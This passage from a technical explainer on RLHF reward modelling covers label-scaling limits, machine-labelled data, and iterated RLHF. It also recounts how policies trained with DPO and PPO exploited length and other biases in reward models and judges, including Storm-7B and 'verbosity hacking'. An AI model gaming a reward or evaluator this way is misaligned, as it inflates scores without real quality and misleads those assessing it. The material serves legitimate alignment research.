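The table compares four candidate curves for how the peak rises with $M$, each with two adjustable constants. For best-of-n, it shows each curve's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the peaks that the curve accounts for.

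| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The predicted curve, $\sqrt{\log M}$, also fitted the larger proxies with clean labels, with a fit of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and 0.972 at 4 billion. The results barely changed when the team replaced best-of-n with the exponential weighting that solves the KL-penalised objective and applied it to the same 8,192 answers.

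For the noisy runs, the team drew each label at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The fits were looser, between 0.947 and 0.963. Aouad and colleagues suggest that noisy labels need more data before the errors average out and the predicted shape appears.

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but it doesn't settle whether growth follows $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, a statistical test couldn't separate the two, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. With clean labels and the two larger proxies, the test favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The difference has little practical importance. If both curves match the measured peaks at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then a thousand times more data (300 million comparisons) would add 0.85 times the gain between those two points under $\sqrt{\log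 M}$, and 1.11 times under $\log M$.

Another complication is that training length grew with the data. The team made one pass through the comparisons in batches of 600, so the proxy with the least data received one update and the proxy with the most received 500. Part of the curve may therefore reflect how quickly a reward model learns from each update rather than how much information the comparisons contain.

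The fit also supports the shape of the curve more than the theory behind it. In the theory, a label gives no information about answers outside the comparisons. All the test answers were new, so the theory predicts no gain on them. The training pairs also didn't overlap. In the theory, such pairs reveal only the better answer in each pair, which is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, however many pairs there are. Much of the proxies' gain came from generalising from the training answers to similar ones, which the theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues themselves describe real reward optimisation as analogous to their selection problem.

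### Do machine labels count?

Aouad and colleagues don't discuss machine labels, so what follows is an inference from their theory. Suppose a reward model learns from 10,000 human comparisons and then labels a million new pairs. It computes every one of those labels from the 10,000 comparisons, perhaps with some random variation from training. Write $T$ for the human comparisons and $L$ for the machine labels. Then for every answer,

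$$\mathbb{E}[R_i \mid T, L] = \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid T]$$

An answer that no person compared still has an expected reward of $\mu$, even after the reward model has labelled it a thousand times. The proof still holds with $M$ at 10,000, so the ceiling stays at 4.45. Counting the machine labels as though people had made them would raise the ceiling to 5.39.

The same point has a more general form in information theory. The data processing inequality states that no computation on a set of observations can increase the information they carry about their source. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to models that train on synthetic data. Let $X$ be the thing to learn, such as what people prefer, let $D$ be the data and let $Z$ be the trained model. If training uses nothing but $D$ and chance, then

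$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An outside signal $S$ raises the limit to $I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$. The second term is the information that $S$ carries about $X$ beyond what $D$ already contains.

A program that checks maths answers or a person who reads new pairs can make the second term positive. For a reward model trained only on $D$, the term is zero. Li and colleagues list frozen judges among the possible outside signals, but freezing a reward model only keeps its standards from shifting. A judge that they trained repeatedly on its own verdicts approved fewer answers in every round and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the answers stayed the same. Freezing the judge would have prevented this drift, but if it had learned only from $D$, its verdicts would still contain no information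 beyond $D$.

### Results that the inference can't explain

This inference doesn't hold for real reward models. It implies that a reward model trained on no human comparisons would be useless, because the ceiling is zero when $M = 0$. But Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained useful reward models without any human comparisons in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*.

The team took web pages about mathematics and cut the text into openings and continuations. For each opening, they treated the real continuation as the chosen answer and the continuations of other passages as rejected ones. Training on 11 million tokens of this data raised the best reward model's score on RewardBench v2 by 7.7 points. It gained 16.1 points on the benchmark's maths questions and 5.4 on its safety questions, which had little to do with the training text. When reward models picked among answers to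 school maths problems, training raised the best accuracy by about 5 points.

The models started low because their scoring layers were untrained, but they still improved, and the gains most likely came from the web text and what the language model had already learned from other text. People wrote that text, and their choices about what to write reflect what they consider correct, relevant and polite. The theory doesn't account for this, because it assumes no prior information about any answer, while a reward model starts from a language model already trained on much of the internet.

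Self-labelling has produced large gains too. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one-sixteenth of a preference dataset, about 44,000 pairs, and it scored 68.8 on RewardBench. They then used the model to label the remaining pairs and trained it on the labels to which it had assigned a probability of at least 80%. Three rounds of this raised the score to 84.2. Training on all the original labels gave 86.2, so self-labelling achieved almost nine-tenths of the improvement available from the remaining original labels without using any of them.

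The gains shrank from 10.2 points in the first round to 3.8 in the second and 1.4 in the third, and the final score stayed below the one for full labelling. We would expect this if self-labelling were drawing out knowledge the model already had, so the result need not contradict the inference. He and colleagues also report that Llama tended to have little room to improve when it started with a quarter of the labels. A modest number of human labels may be enough to show a language model which of the many distinctions it can already make matter to people.

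West-of-N fits the inference better, since the student only matched its teacher's accuracy. The student gained 1.6 percentage points, and a simpler reading than new information is that the teacher, which compared answers side by side, had learned more from the same comparisons than an ordinary reward model could, and passed it on. The gain can look like the effect of new information because Pace and colleagues note that doubling the human data usually adds about one point.

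Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer an explanation for gains of this kind. A language model can easily calculate how probable an answer is, but finding its most probable answer can be extremely hard. They sampled 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Without outside feedback, this often beat the model's usual method of choosing the most likely word at each step. Training the model on the selected answers then made part of the improvement permanent. Huang and colleagues call the gain computational rather than statistical because the model already contained the knowledge but needed more computation to use it.

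A more fundamental objection is that classical information theory may be the wrong measure, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who can immediately work out everything that follows from the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games using only the rules and games against itself. By the classical measure, it learned almost nothing, because the rules already determine the best moves. The paper proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and by that measure, computation can create information.

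This is a good reason not to assume that a method has no benefit because it adds no new information. But the comparison with AlphaZero is limited, because the rules of chess determine who has won, so enough computation can answer any question about the game. If 10,000 comparisons and everything else the model has read leave open what people would have said about some kind of answer, more computation can't settle it.

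Suppose that in all 10,000 human pairs, the more confident answer was also the more accurate one. A reward model could fit these labels by rewarding accuracy, confidence or a mixture. If it then labels a million new pairs, some will contain a confident mistake and a hesitant correct answer, and its labels on those pairs will depend on the mixture it learned. The million labels provide no evidence about which mixture is right, but a few dozen human labels on pairs like these would.

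The inference therefore holds in a weaker form than the formula suggests. Machine labels can help a reward model or a policy make fuller use of human comparisons and of what it learned in pretraining, and the gain is sometimes large. But they can't correct errors in what the reward model had already learned about human preferences before it produced the labels.

### Human labels, policy training and choosing what to compare

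The scaling law has not yet been tested on human labels. Aouad and colleagues took both labels and scores from a reward model, and their noisy labels contained only random disagreement. People also make systematic mistakes, and training on more comparisons from the same people would reproduce those mistakes more faithfully.

Best-of-n and the exponential weighting both used answers that the starting policy had already written, without training it further. PPO does train the policy, so the peak under PPO may follow a different curve.

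The theory also assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without using earlier results. Using them can help a great deal. With 10,000 error-free comparisons, a knockout tournament finds the best of 10,001 answers, which is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. Comparing every pair among 141 answers reached only 2.6.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used adaptive collection to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which answer in a pair would win, and the algorithm requested a label for the pair on which their predictions varied most. It updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels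 for answers from the original policy.

Part of the saving comes from continuous updating, which beat the older method even when the algorithm chose pairs at random. The labels came from a larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also judged the results, so this too was a simulation. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels collected with their method would match a billion collected in advance, but they extrapolate from runs with at most 200,000 labels.

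The method still relies mostly on machine judgements. The reward model's scores drive every policy update, including updates on pairs that never go to the outside labeller. The algorithm sends the labeller the pairs on which the reward model is least certain. This makes good use of a labelling budget, but it can miss errors that all hundred networks share, because their predictions agree on those pairs and the algorithm doesn't send them to the labeller.

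## Storm-7B: when reward-model labels made answers longer

Many reward models mistakenly prefer longer answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem while building Storm-7B, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, which they describe in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. (They are a separate team from the one that built Skywork-Reward-V2.) After three rounds of DPO, two of them on labels from a reward model, the policy's answers averaged about 5,600 characters, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. The team then repeated the training with a length penalty.

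### Three rounds of DPO

Liu and colleagues started from OpenChat 3.5, an open model built on Mistral 7B. Their prompts came from Nectar, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had ranked several answers to each prompt. The first round of DPO training needed no reward model because it used the two top-ranked answers to each prompt as a preference pair.

In the second and third rounds, the latest policy generated two answers to each prompt, and the reward model Starling-RM-34B scored them. The higher-scoring answer became the chosen one. This is iterative DPO, which alternates between labelling fresh on-policy pairs and training on them. The fresh pairs mattered, because extra passes over the first-round data brought no significant gain.

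Starling-RM-34B headed the list of top models when Ai2 launched *RewardBench*, the benchmark that NVIDIA used to choose its own labeller, and it agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers 80.7% of the time. But Zhu, Frick and colleagues had trained it on GPT-4's rankings in the Nectar dataset, and they warn in *Starling-RM-34B* that it probably shares GPT-4's preferences, "including longer responses".

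### Comparing answers at equal length

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's answer to each question with one that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote, and gives the probability that the policy's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate.

A model can raise its raw win rate just by writing more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model against its own standard answers, which would score 50% against themselves by definition. The model's win rate was 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when they asked it to be concise.

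Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of question $x$. The $\tanh$ function levels off, so each further increase in length has less effect. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the questions gives the length-controlled win rate. If $\phi = 0.8$, for example, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 65% of the time, and the correction brings that back to 50%.

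With the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the same three instructions. The correction also raised the correlation with the model ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. But it is imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to write changed. And if nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, there are few pairs of similar length to fit the regression to, so its estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

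### The run without a penalty

The table gives the results on AlpacaEval 2, on Arena-Hard (500 difficult user requests) and on MT-Bench.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.4% | 17.7% | 13.0% | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 30.4% | 29.6% | 22.1% | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | 18.1% | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 20.7% | 7.02 |

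On the raw win rate, the unpenalised policy beat GPT-4 comfortably. At equal length it lost, and about 12 points of its win rate disappeared. (The text of the paper gives the length-controlled rate itself as 12%, but the table shows that 12 points is the gap between the two rates.)

The length-controlled rate rose from 29.6% to 45.5% over the two rounds with reward-model labels, so GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers higher even after adjustment for their length. Meanwhile, the policy lost 4 of the 9 points it had gained on Arena-Hard in the first round.

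In the sample answers, the extra length came partly from repetition. Asked how to teach a cat French, the unpenalised policy gave ten steps, then a "more detailed breakdown" of the same advice, then a practical example in seven more steps, and was starting another example when it hit the length limit. Its answer about why the moon is visible by day repeated its list of reasons several times and claimed that a full moon can "appear brighter than the sun".

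### How a small preference grows

Even a weak length bias in the reward model can be enough to cause this. Suppose that the quality gaps between pairs of answers follow a normal distribution, and that the reward model adds a small bonus for length, which typically shifts the score gap by a fifth as much as quality does. Length then accounts for only about 4% of the variation in score gaps, but it reverses about 6% of the labels, mostly on pairs of similar quality. Every reversal favours the longer answer, so the longer answer wins 56% of the pairs instead of 50%.

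DPO on these pairs makes the policy a little wordier. In the next round, both answers in each pair come from the wordier policy, and the reward model again tends to score the longer one higher. The pairs don't include the shorter answers that the policy used to write, so the labels don't show that its answers have become longer overall.

Iterative DPO also weakened the usual limit on how far the policy could drift. Liu and colleagues used the latest policy as the new reference in each round, so the KL penalty covered only the distance moved in that round. If each round solved the KL-penalised objective exactly, two rounds with the same reward model would have the same effect as one round with half the $\beta$, so the exponential weighting of the reward model's errors would compound from round to round.

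Liu and colleagues didn't report how often Starling-RM-34B chose the longer answer, so the 56% is only an illustration. Another of their results points to a bias towards length in the reward model. When they used it to pick the best of 64 answers from the finished, penalised model, a step that involved no DPO, the average length rose 14%, from 2,045 to 2,340 characters. Some of the longer answers may have been better, however.

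### Charging for length

The penalty came from Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They subtract a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the reward for every token and then redo the algebra behind DPO. Write $u$ for the quantity that the ordinary DPO loss puts inside $\sigma$, and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer. The new loss is

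$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u + \alpha(|y^+| - |y^-|)\big)\Big]$$

Differentiating the loss shows how hard each pair pushes on the policy. The push is proportional to

$$\sigma\big(-u - \alpha(|y^+| - |y^-|)\big)$$

At the start of a round, the policy is identical to its reference copy, so $u = 0$. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.02$. If both answers have the same length, the factor is 0.5, as in plain DPO. It is 0.12 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.88 if it is 100 tokens shorter. With a 100-token difference, a pair in which the shorter answer was chosen therefore starts with more than seven times the influence of a pair in which the longer one was chosen.

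This length penalty is large. In the exact solution, the reward $r$ becomes $r - \alpha|y|$, so an answer that is 100 tokens longer needs 2 more points of reward to make up for its length. Under Bradley-Terry, a 2-point gap means that 88% of people would prefer the longer answer.

The team took its target length from the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, where the top models wrote about 2,000 characters per answer. Their own starting model wrote only 1,376, so they left the penalty out of the first round. The policy's answers grew to 2,058 characters in that round, and the penalty then kept them near that length, at 1,938 after the second round and 2,045 after the third.

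### What the penalty fixed, and what it didn't

The length-controlled win rate reached 50.5%, five points higher than without the penalty, and the raw rate was almost the same. On MT-Bench the penalised model was clearly the best of the four. On Arena-Hard it recovered 2.6 of the 4 lost points but still scored below the model after one round of DPO, so length probably wasn't the only problem in the later rounds.

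The score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, also fell. It was 72.0% for the starting model and 73.7% after the first round, then 66.4% after the second and 65.8% after the third. Nearly all of the fall came in the second round, which introduced both the reward-model labels and the length penalty, so either could be responsible. A length penalty might discourage a model from writing out its working, but there is no maths score for the run without the penalty to compare. The score on a test of truthfulness rose from 52.5% to 57.6%.

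Shorter answers weren't necessarily more accurate, either. The penalised model's answer about the moon is far more readable, but it includes the false claim that the moon is easiest to see by day near new moon, when it is in fact nearly invisible.

The headline result is also partly circular. GPT-4's rankings supplied the first-round pairs and trained Starling-RM-34B, which labelled the rest. A version of GPT-4 then judged the finished model. Llama 3 70B Instruct, with ten times as many parameters, had a length-controlled win rate of only 34.4% on the same leaderboard. Storm-7B had probably learned a good deal about which answers GPT-4 rates highly, as well as how to answer questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 was only a proxy for human judgement, and length control does not correct for any other bias the labeller and the judge shared.

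### Overoptimisation in DPO

DPO lengthens answers even when people supply the labels, so not all of the extra length can be attributed to the reward model. Park and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Although these differences are small, DPO produced policies whose answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

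Most of the lengthening happened early. In one run on the dialogue data, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point, and further training only increased length and KL divergence. A run with the length penalty kept improving for two full passes. It finished with a higher win rate, answers little more than half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that plain DPO quickly learned length, which is an easy feature, and then failed to learn subtler ones.

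DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Its loss replaces the reward with a scaled log-ratio, called the implicit reward, which acts as the policy's own score for an answer. Park and colleagues found little or no relation between this score and length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in the score on answers that the trained policy wrote. Checking for length bias only on the training data would have missed this.

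Length is one of several routes to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* charts how quality rises and then falls under DPO. In its experiments, runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. Adding the length penalty changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied on length more than larger ones.

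The same paper traces the problem to answers missing from the preference data. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, A, B and C, all equally likely at first, and two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, even if almost all the probability goes to C, which isn't in the data. Real datasets leave out vastly more answers. For DPO and a related method, SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of the policy's answers, so the problem is hard to detect from training statistics.

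### When a policy labels its own answers

A policy trained with DPO has an implicit reward, which a developer can use to label new pairs without a separate reward model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, using a method they call DICE. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. The answer with the highest implicit reward becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one.

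The implicit reward labelled the policy's own answers fairly well. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same preference data. But the answers it chose were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it rejected, a far bigger gap than in any of the human data.

Chen and colleagues corrected the labels without changing the loss. They subtracted a per-character penalty from each score and searched for the penalty that would make the chosen and rejected answers equally long on average. The best setting brought the average difference in length down to −21 characters. The table shows the effect after one round for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on its own labels.

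| Correction for length | Average length (characters) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 13.3% |
| Set to equalise average lengths | 2,109 | 18.9% |
| Twice that strength | 876 | 14.4% |

Zephyr's controlled rate had been 12.7% before this round, so self-labelling without the correction barely raised it. Doubling the correction removed most of the benefit. The full method, which mixes in some of the original preference data, raised Zephyr's rate to 20.7% after two rounds and that of a model based on Llama 3 from 18.2% to 27.6%. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds.

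### Later findings on length

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) later measured a reward model's length bias more directly in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons. The model's scores matched people's preferences 80.7% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer, but 56.9% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off.

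Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer tracked those predictions. The reward model's overall accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.8%. They then used each version to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The policy trained on the corrected labels gave answers averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 for the uncorrected labels, and its length-controlled win rate against the starting model was 62.2%, compared with 58.6%. Labels with a simple per-token penalty led to a slightly worse win rate than the uncorrected labels, at 57.7%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) likewise reports that DPO did better with debiased labels than with Park and colleagues' penalty in the loss.

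The penalty's strength doesn't carry over well from one project to another. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) applied the penalty to MultiPref, a public dataset of human preferences. At 0.02 per token, the setting that worked for Storm-7B, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the starting model's answers. At 0.005, the penalty removed 77% of DPO's lengthening in a small model and 89% in a larger one. Even this weaker penalty overcorrected, because the policy's implicit reward now favoured the shorter of two answers. Correcting for length can also shift the bias to other features, such as formatting, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes.

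Another approach changes how DPO calculates its implicit reward. The reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer can get a larger total whatever its quality. *Limite 1B* (2026), which describes a small language model, uses the average per token instead. Averaging removes one source of length bias but doesn't correct the labels. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that SamPO, a related method, made answers even longer than plain DPO did.

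Labels can also make answers shorter. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model sound more conversational, using pairs labelled by an LLM judge. The judge preferred the shorter answer in 68% of pairs, and in one run the median answer shrank to 75 characters. Balancing the lengths across the dataset didn't help, and neither did keeping the two answers in each pair within 30 characters of each other. Conversational answers tend to be short, so a policy that learns the style also learns to write shorter answers.

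Companies still run into the original length problem in production. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe a model at the Russian company T-Tech that handles 116 million requests a month. During reinforcement learning, the model gained reward by writing more, which they call "verbosity hacking". In response, they reduced the reward based on how each answer's length compared with that of a larger model's answer to the same prompt, and raised the KL penalty. A baseline for each prompt is more sensible than a fixed penalty per token, since a request for an essay needs a longer answer than a request for a date. They also tried adding the company's own preference data to the reward model's training. On internal requests, the resulting policy wrote 362 tokens on average instead of 286, and scored lower.

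None of these methods can determine from the labels alone how long answers should be. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a set of preference labels is equally consistent with longer answers being better and with every labeller having the same bias towards them. Their method estimates each labeller's bias, but only relative to the other labellers. The developer has to decide how much of the shared preference to keep, or find some labellers known to be free of the bias.

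## Iterated RLHF: relabelling after every round

In its later rounds, Storm-7B trained on fresh answers, but the same reward model labelled them every time. In iterated RLHF, people compare answers from the newest policy after each round of training, the developer trains a new reward model on their labels, and the next round uses that reward model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) names Claude and the Llama series among the systems trained this way. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace the method to Anthropic researchers, who used it in 2022 because their reward model had been trained on few high-scoring answers and scored such answers unreliably.

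### The 2022 prediction

OpenAI's simulation used a single batch of labels, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also derives a formula for several rounds. Under PPO, a run that covers a distance $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence) raises the gold score by $d(a - b\log d)$. Suppose a developer splits that distance into $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. Each round gains $(d/k)\big(a - b\log(d/k)\big)$, so together they gain

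$$R_k(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

This is $b\,d\log k$ more than a single run. With $b = 0.2$, $d = 5$ and $k = 4$, the extra gain is about 1.4. If $a = 1$, a single run gains 3.4 and four rounds gain 4.8.

The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round. It also assumes that $d$ adds up across rounds, so four rounds of 1.25 take the policy a distance of 5 from its starting point.

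Taken literally, the formula implies unlimited gains with enough rounds. Very short rounds would use only the steep beginning of the PPO curve, where the curve can't be right, so Gao and colleagues say the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. The formula also leaves $a$ unchanged, so ordinary noise in the scores slows improvement as much in the last round as in the first.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

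Wolf and colleagues ran the full cycle four times. Their labeller was a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, the same one that Coste and colleagues had used. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold model labels the pairs.
3. A new proxy learns from the labels, starting from the same base model each time.
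4. PPO trains the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps, with a very weak KL penalty.

The team ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds and measured the gold score on 2,000 other prompts.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence reached about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

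Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, as the policy's answers became less like those used to train the new reward model.

### Keeping the labels and restarting the policy

The team tried training each new proxy on only the latest 1,000 comparisons, on 1,000 sampled from all rounds, or on everything collected so far. Using everything worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. The mixed sample did slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Using all the data makes each reward model slower to train than the last, but it needs no extra labels.

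Even the latest comparisons alone were much better than the first round's, although there were no more of them, so fresh answers help in their own right. Why pooling helps is less clear, because no run used 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers. Much of the benefit could come from having more comparisons, since OpenAI's proxies barely beat guessing with fewer than about 2,000, and the first round here had 1,000.

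With the smaller proxy reward models, averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far did no better than using the latest one. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score performed almost as well as pooling the data by the time training reached the fourth round. Both of these methods require running every old reward model during training.

Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite the new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied. PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy still writes, and the labeller has little basis for choosing between two nearly identical answers.

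As a compromise, the team started some policies from weights partway between the beginning and the end of the previous round. These policies improved on average, particularly with the larger proxy, but the worst runs never recovered. Restarting discards the policy's training but keeps the labels, which usually cost the most.

The 2022 formula describes a policy that continues from the previous round, which was the least successful arrangement here. But these results aren't a fair test of the formula, because the formula divides one distance into short rounds, while each round in this experiment was long enough to cause overoptimisation.

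Asghari and colleagues had more success continuing from the last policy, using much shorter rounds. In one schedule, they collected 25,600 labels at a time, pooled them all and restarted both models, much like Wolf and colleagues' best recipe. This beat collecting all the labels in advance, but updating both models after every 64 labels, without restarting, did better still. These continuous runs also collapsed after a while, until the team added a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. Continuing from the last policy can therefore work, but it seems to require small steps and some protection against collapse.

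Repeated rounds are also not generally guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which retraining converges on a reward model that another round of optimisation and labelling would leave unchanged. The theorem assumes that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers, and PPO doesn't generally meet that condition. Each new reward model could fix one fault and introduce another. The gap narrowed in these experiments, but four rounds are too few to rule out such a cycle.

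### New labels and recycled labels

In iterated RLHF, people provide new judgements in each round, or a gold model does so in their place in a simulation. In iterated self-labelling, which Pace and colleagues tried with West-of-N, a reward model trained on earlier labels provides each round's labels. Both methods produce new data, but only new outside judgements can reveal a mistake that the reward model makes consistently.

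Suppose a reward model gives 2 extra points to any answer that ends with an inspirational quotation, but people don't care whether an answer has one. For 1,000 pairs of equally good answers in which only one answer has a quotation, the reward model predicts that people will choose that answer about 880 times, but they choose it about 500 times. Training the reward model on people's labels shrinks the bonus.

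If the old reward model labels the pairs, it chooses the quotation all 1,000 times, and the new model learns an even larger bonus. Drawing the labels at random with the reward model's own probabilities doesn't help either, because the quotation then wins about 880 times, exactly as predicted. Write $g$ for the score gap between two answers and $p$ for the share of labels that favour the first. Training on the Bradley-Terry loss pushes $g$ in proportion to

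$$p - \sigma(g)$$

If the reward model supplies the probabilities, then $p = \sigma(g)$ and the push is zero, however wrong $g$ may be.

Collecting new human labels on old answers can also fail to expose the mistake. If the original policy added a quotation to one answer in a thousand, only about one pair in 500 would have a quotation in just one of its answers. Once the policy has learned to add quotations to 30% of its answers, 42% of random pairs do. At 99%, the share falls to 2%, and nearly all the other pairs have quotations in both answers, so choosing between them reveals nothing about the bonus. This is a reason to relabel before a behaviour becomes universal, and to compare some new answers with older ones.

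New labels from people who share the reward model's bias toward quotations would only confirm that bias. Neither Wolf and colleagues' simulation nor OpenAI's can show this problem.

Developers can also reuse old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a method that retrains the reward model with more weight on old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output. This produced better policies in summarisation and chat without new labels or new answers. But the method can't correct a fault that never appeared in the old comparisons, because reweighting doesn't add new ones.

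### A direct comparison

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, compared retraining with and without new human labels. An LLM first labelled about 40,000 pairs, a quarter of Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and the team trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for the pairs most likely to be mislabelled, which were those whose training labels the reward model's scores contradicted or only weakly supported. In each of five rounds, the team replaced the LLM's labels with human ones on about 1,600 of these pairs and trained a new reward model.

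The table gives the reward model's accuracy on separate test pairs.

| Round | No human labels | Human labels added | Human labels added, with extra weight and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 76.0% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 73.5% | 75.3% | 84.7% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 75.0% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 75.8% | 87.7% |

Five rounds without human labels made almost no difference. On Reddit summaries, accuracy also rose only from 74.7% to 75.2% without human labels, compared with 83.7% for the full method. He et al. had found large gains from self-labelling, but their reward model started with a small set of human labels and could use what it learned from them to label many unlabelled pairs. Here an LLM had already labelled every pair, so self-labelling probably had less to add.

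More surprisingly, about 8,000 human labels made almost no difference when the team simply mixed them with the LLM's labels (middle column). New human labels can evidently have little effect when machine labels greatly outnumber them. The full method counted each human label four times and left out the LLM labels that looked doubtful.

The experiment has a serious weakness, because its "human" labels weren't the original ones. To remove human mistakes, Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on the whole human dataset, then reversed the 25% of labels it disagreed with (20% for the summaries). A policy trained on the resulting labels did win more often. But the labels the test treated as correct now partly reflected a reward model's judgement, which may be easier for another reward model to learn than raw human choices. The pairs also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tests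 only the effect of relabelling existing answers.

### Choosing which pairs people label

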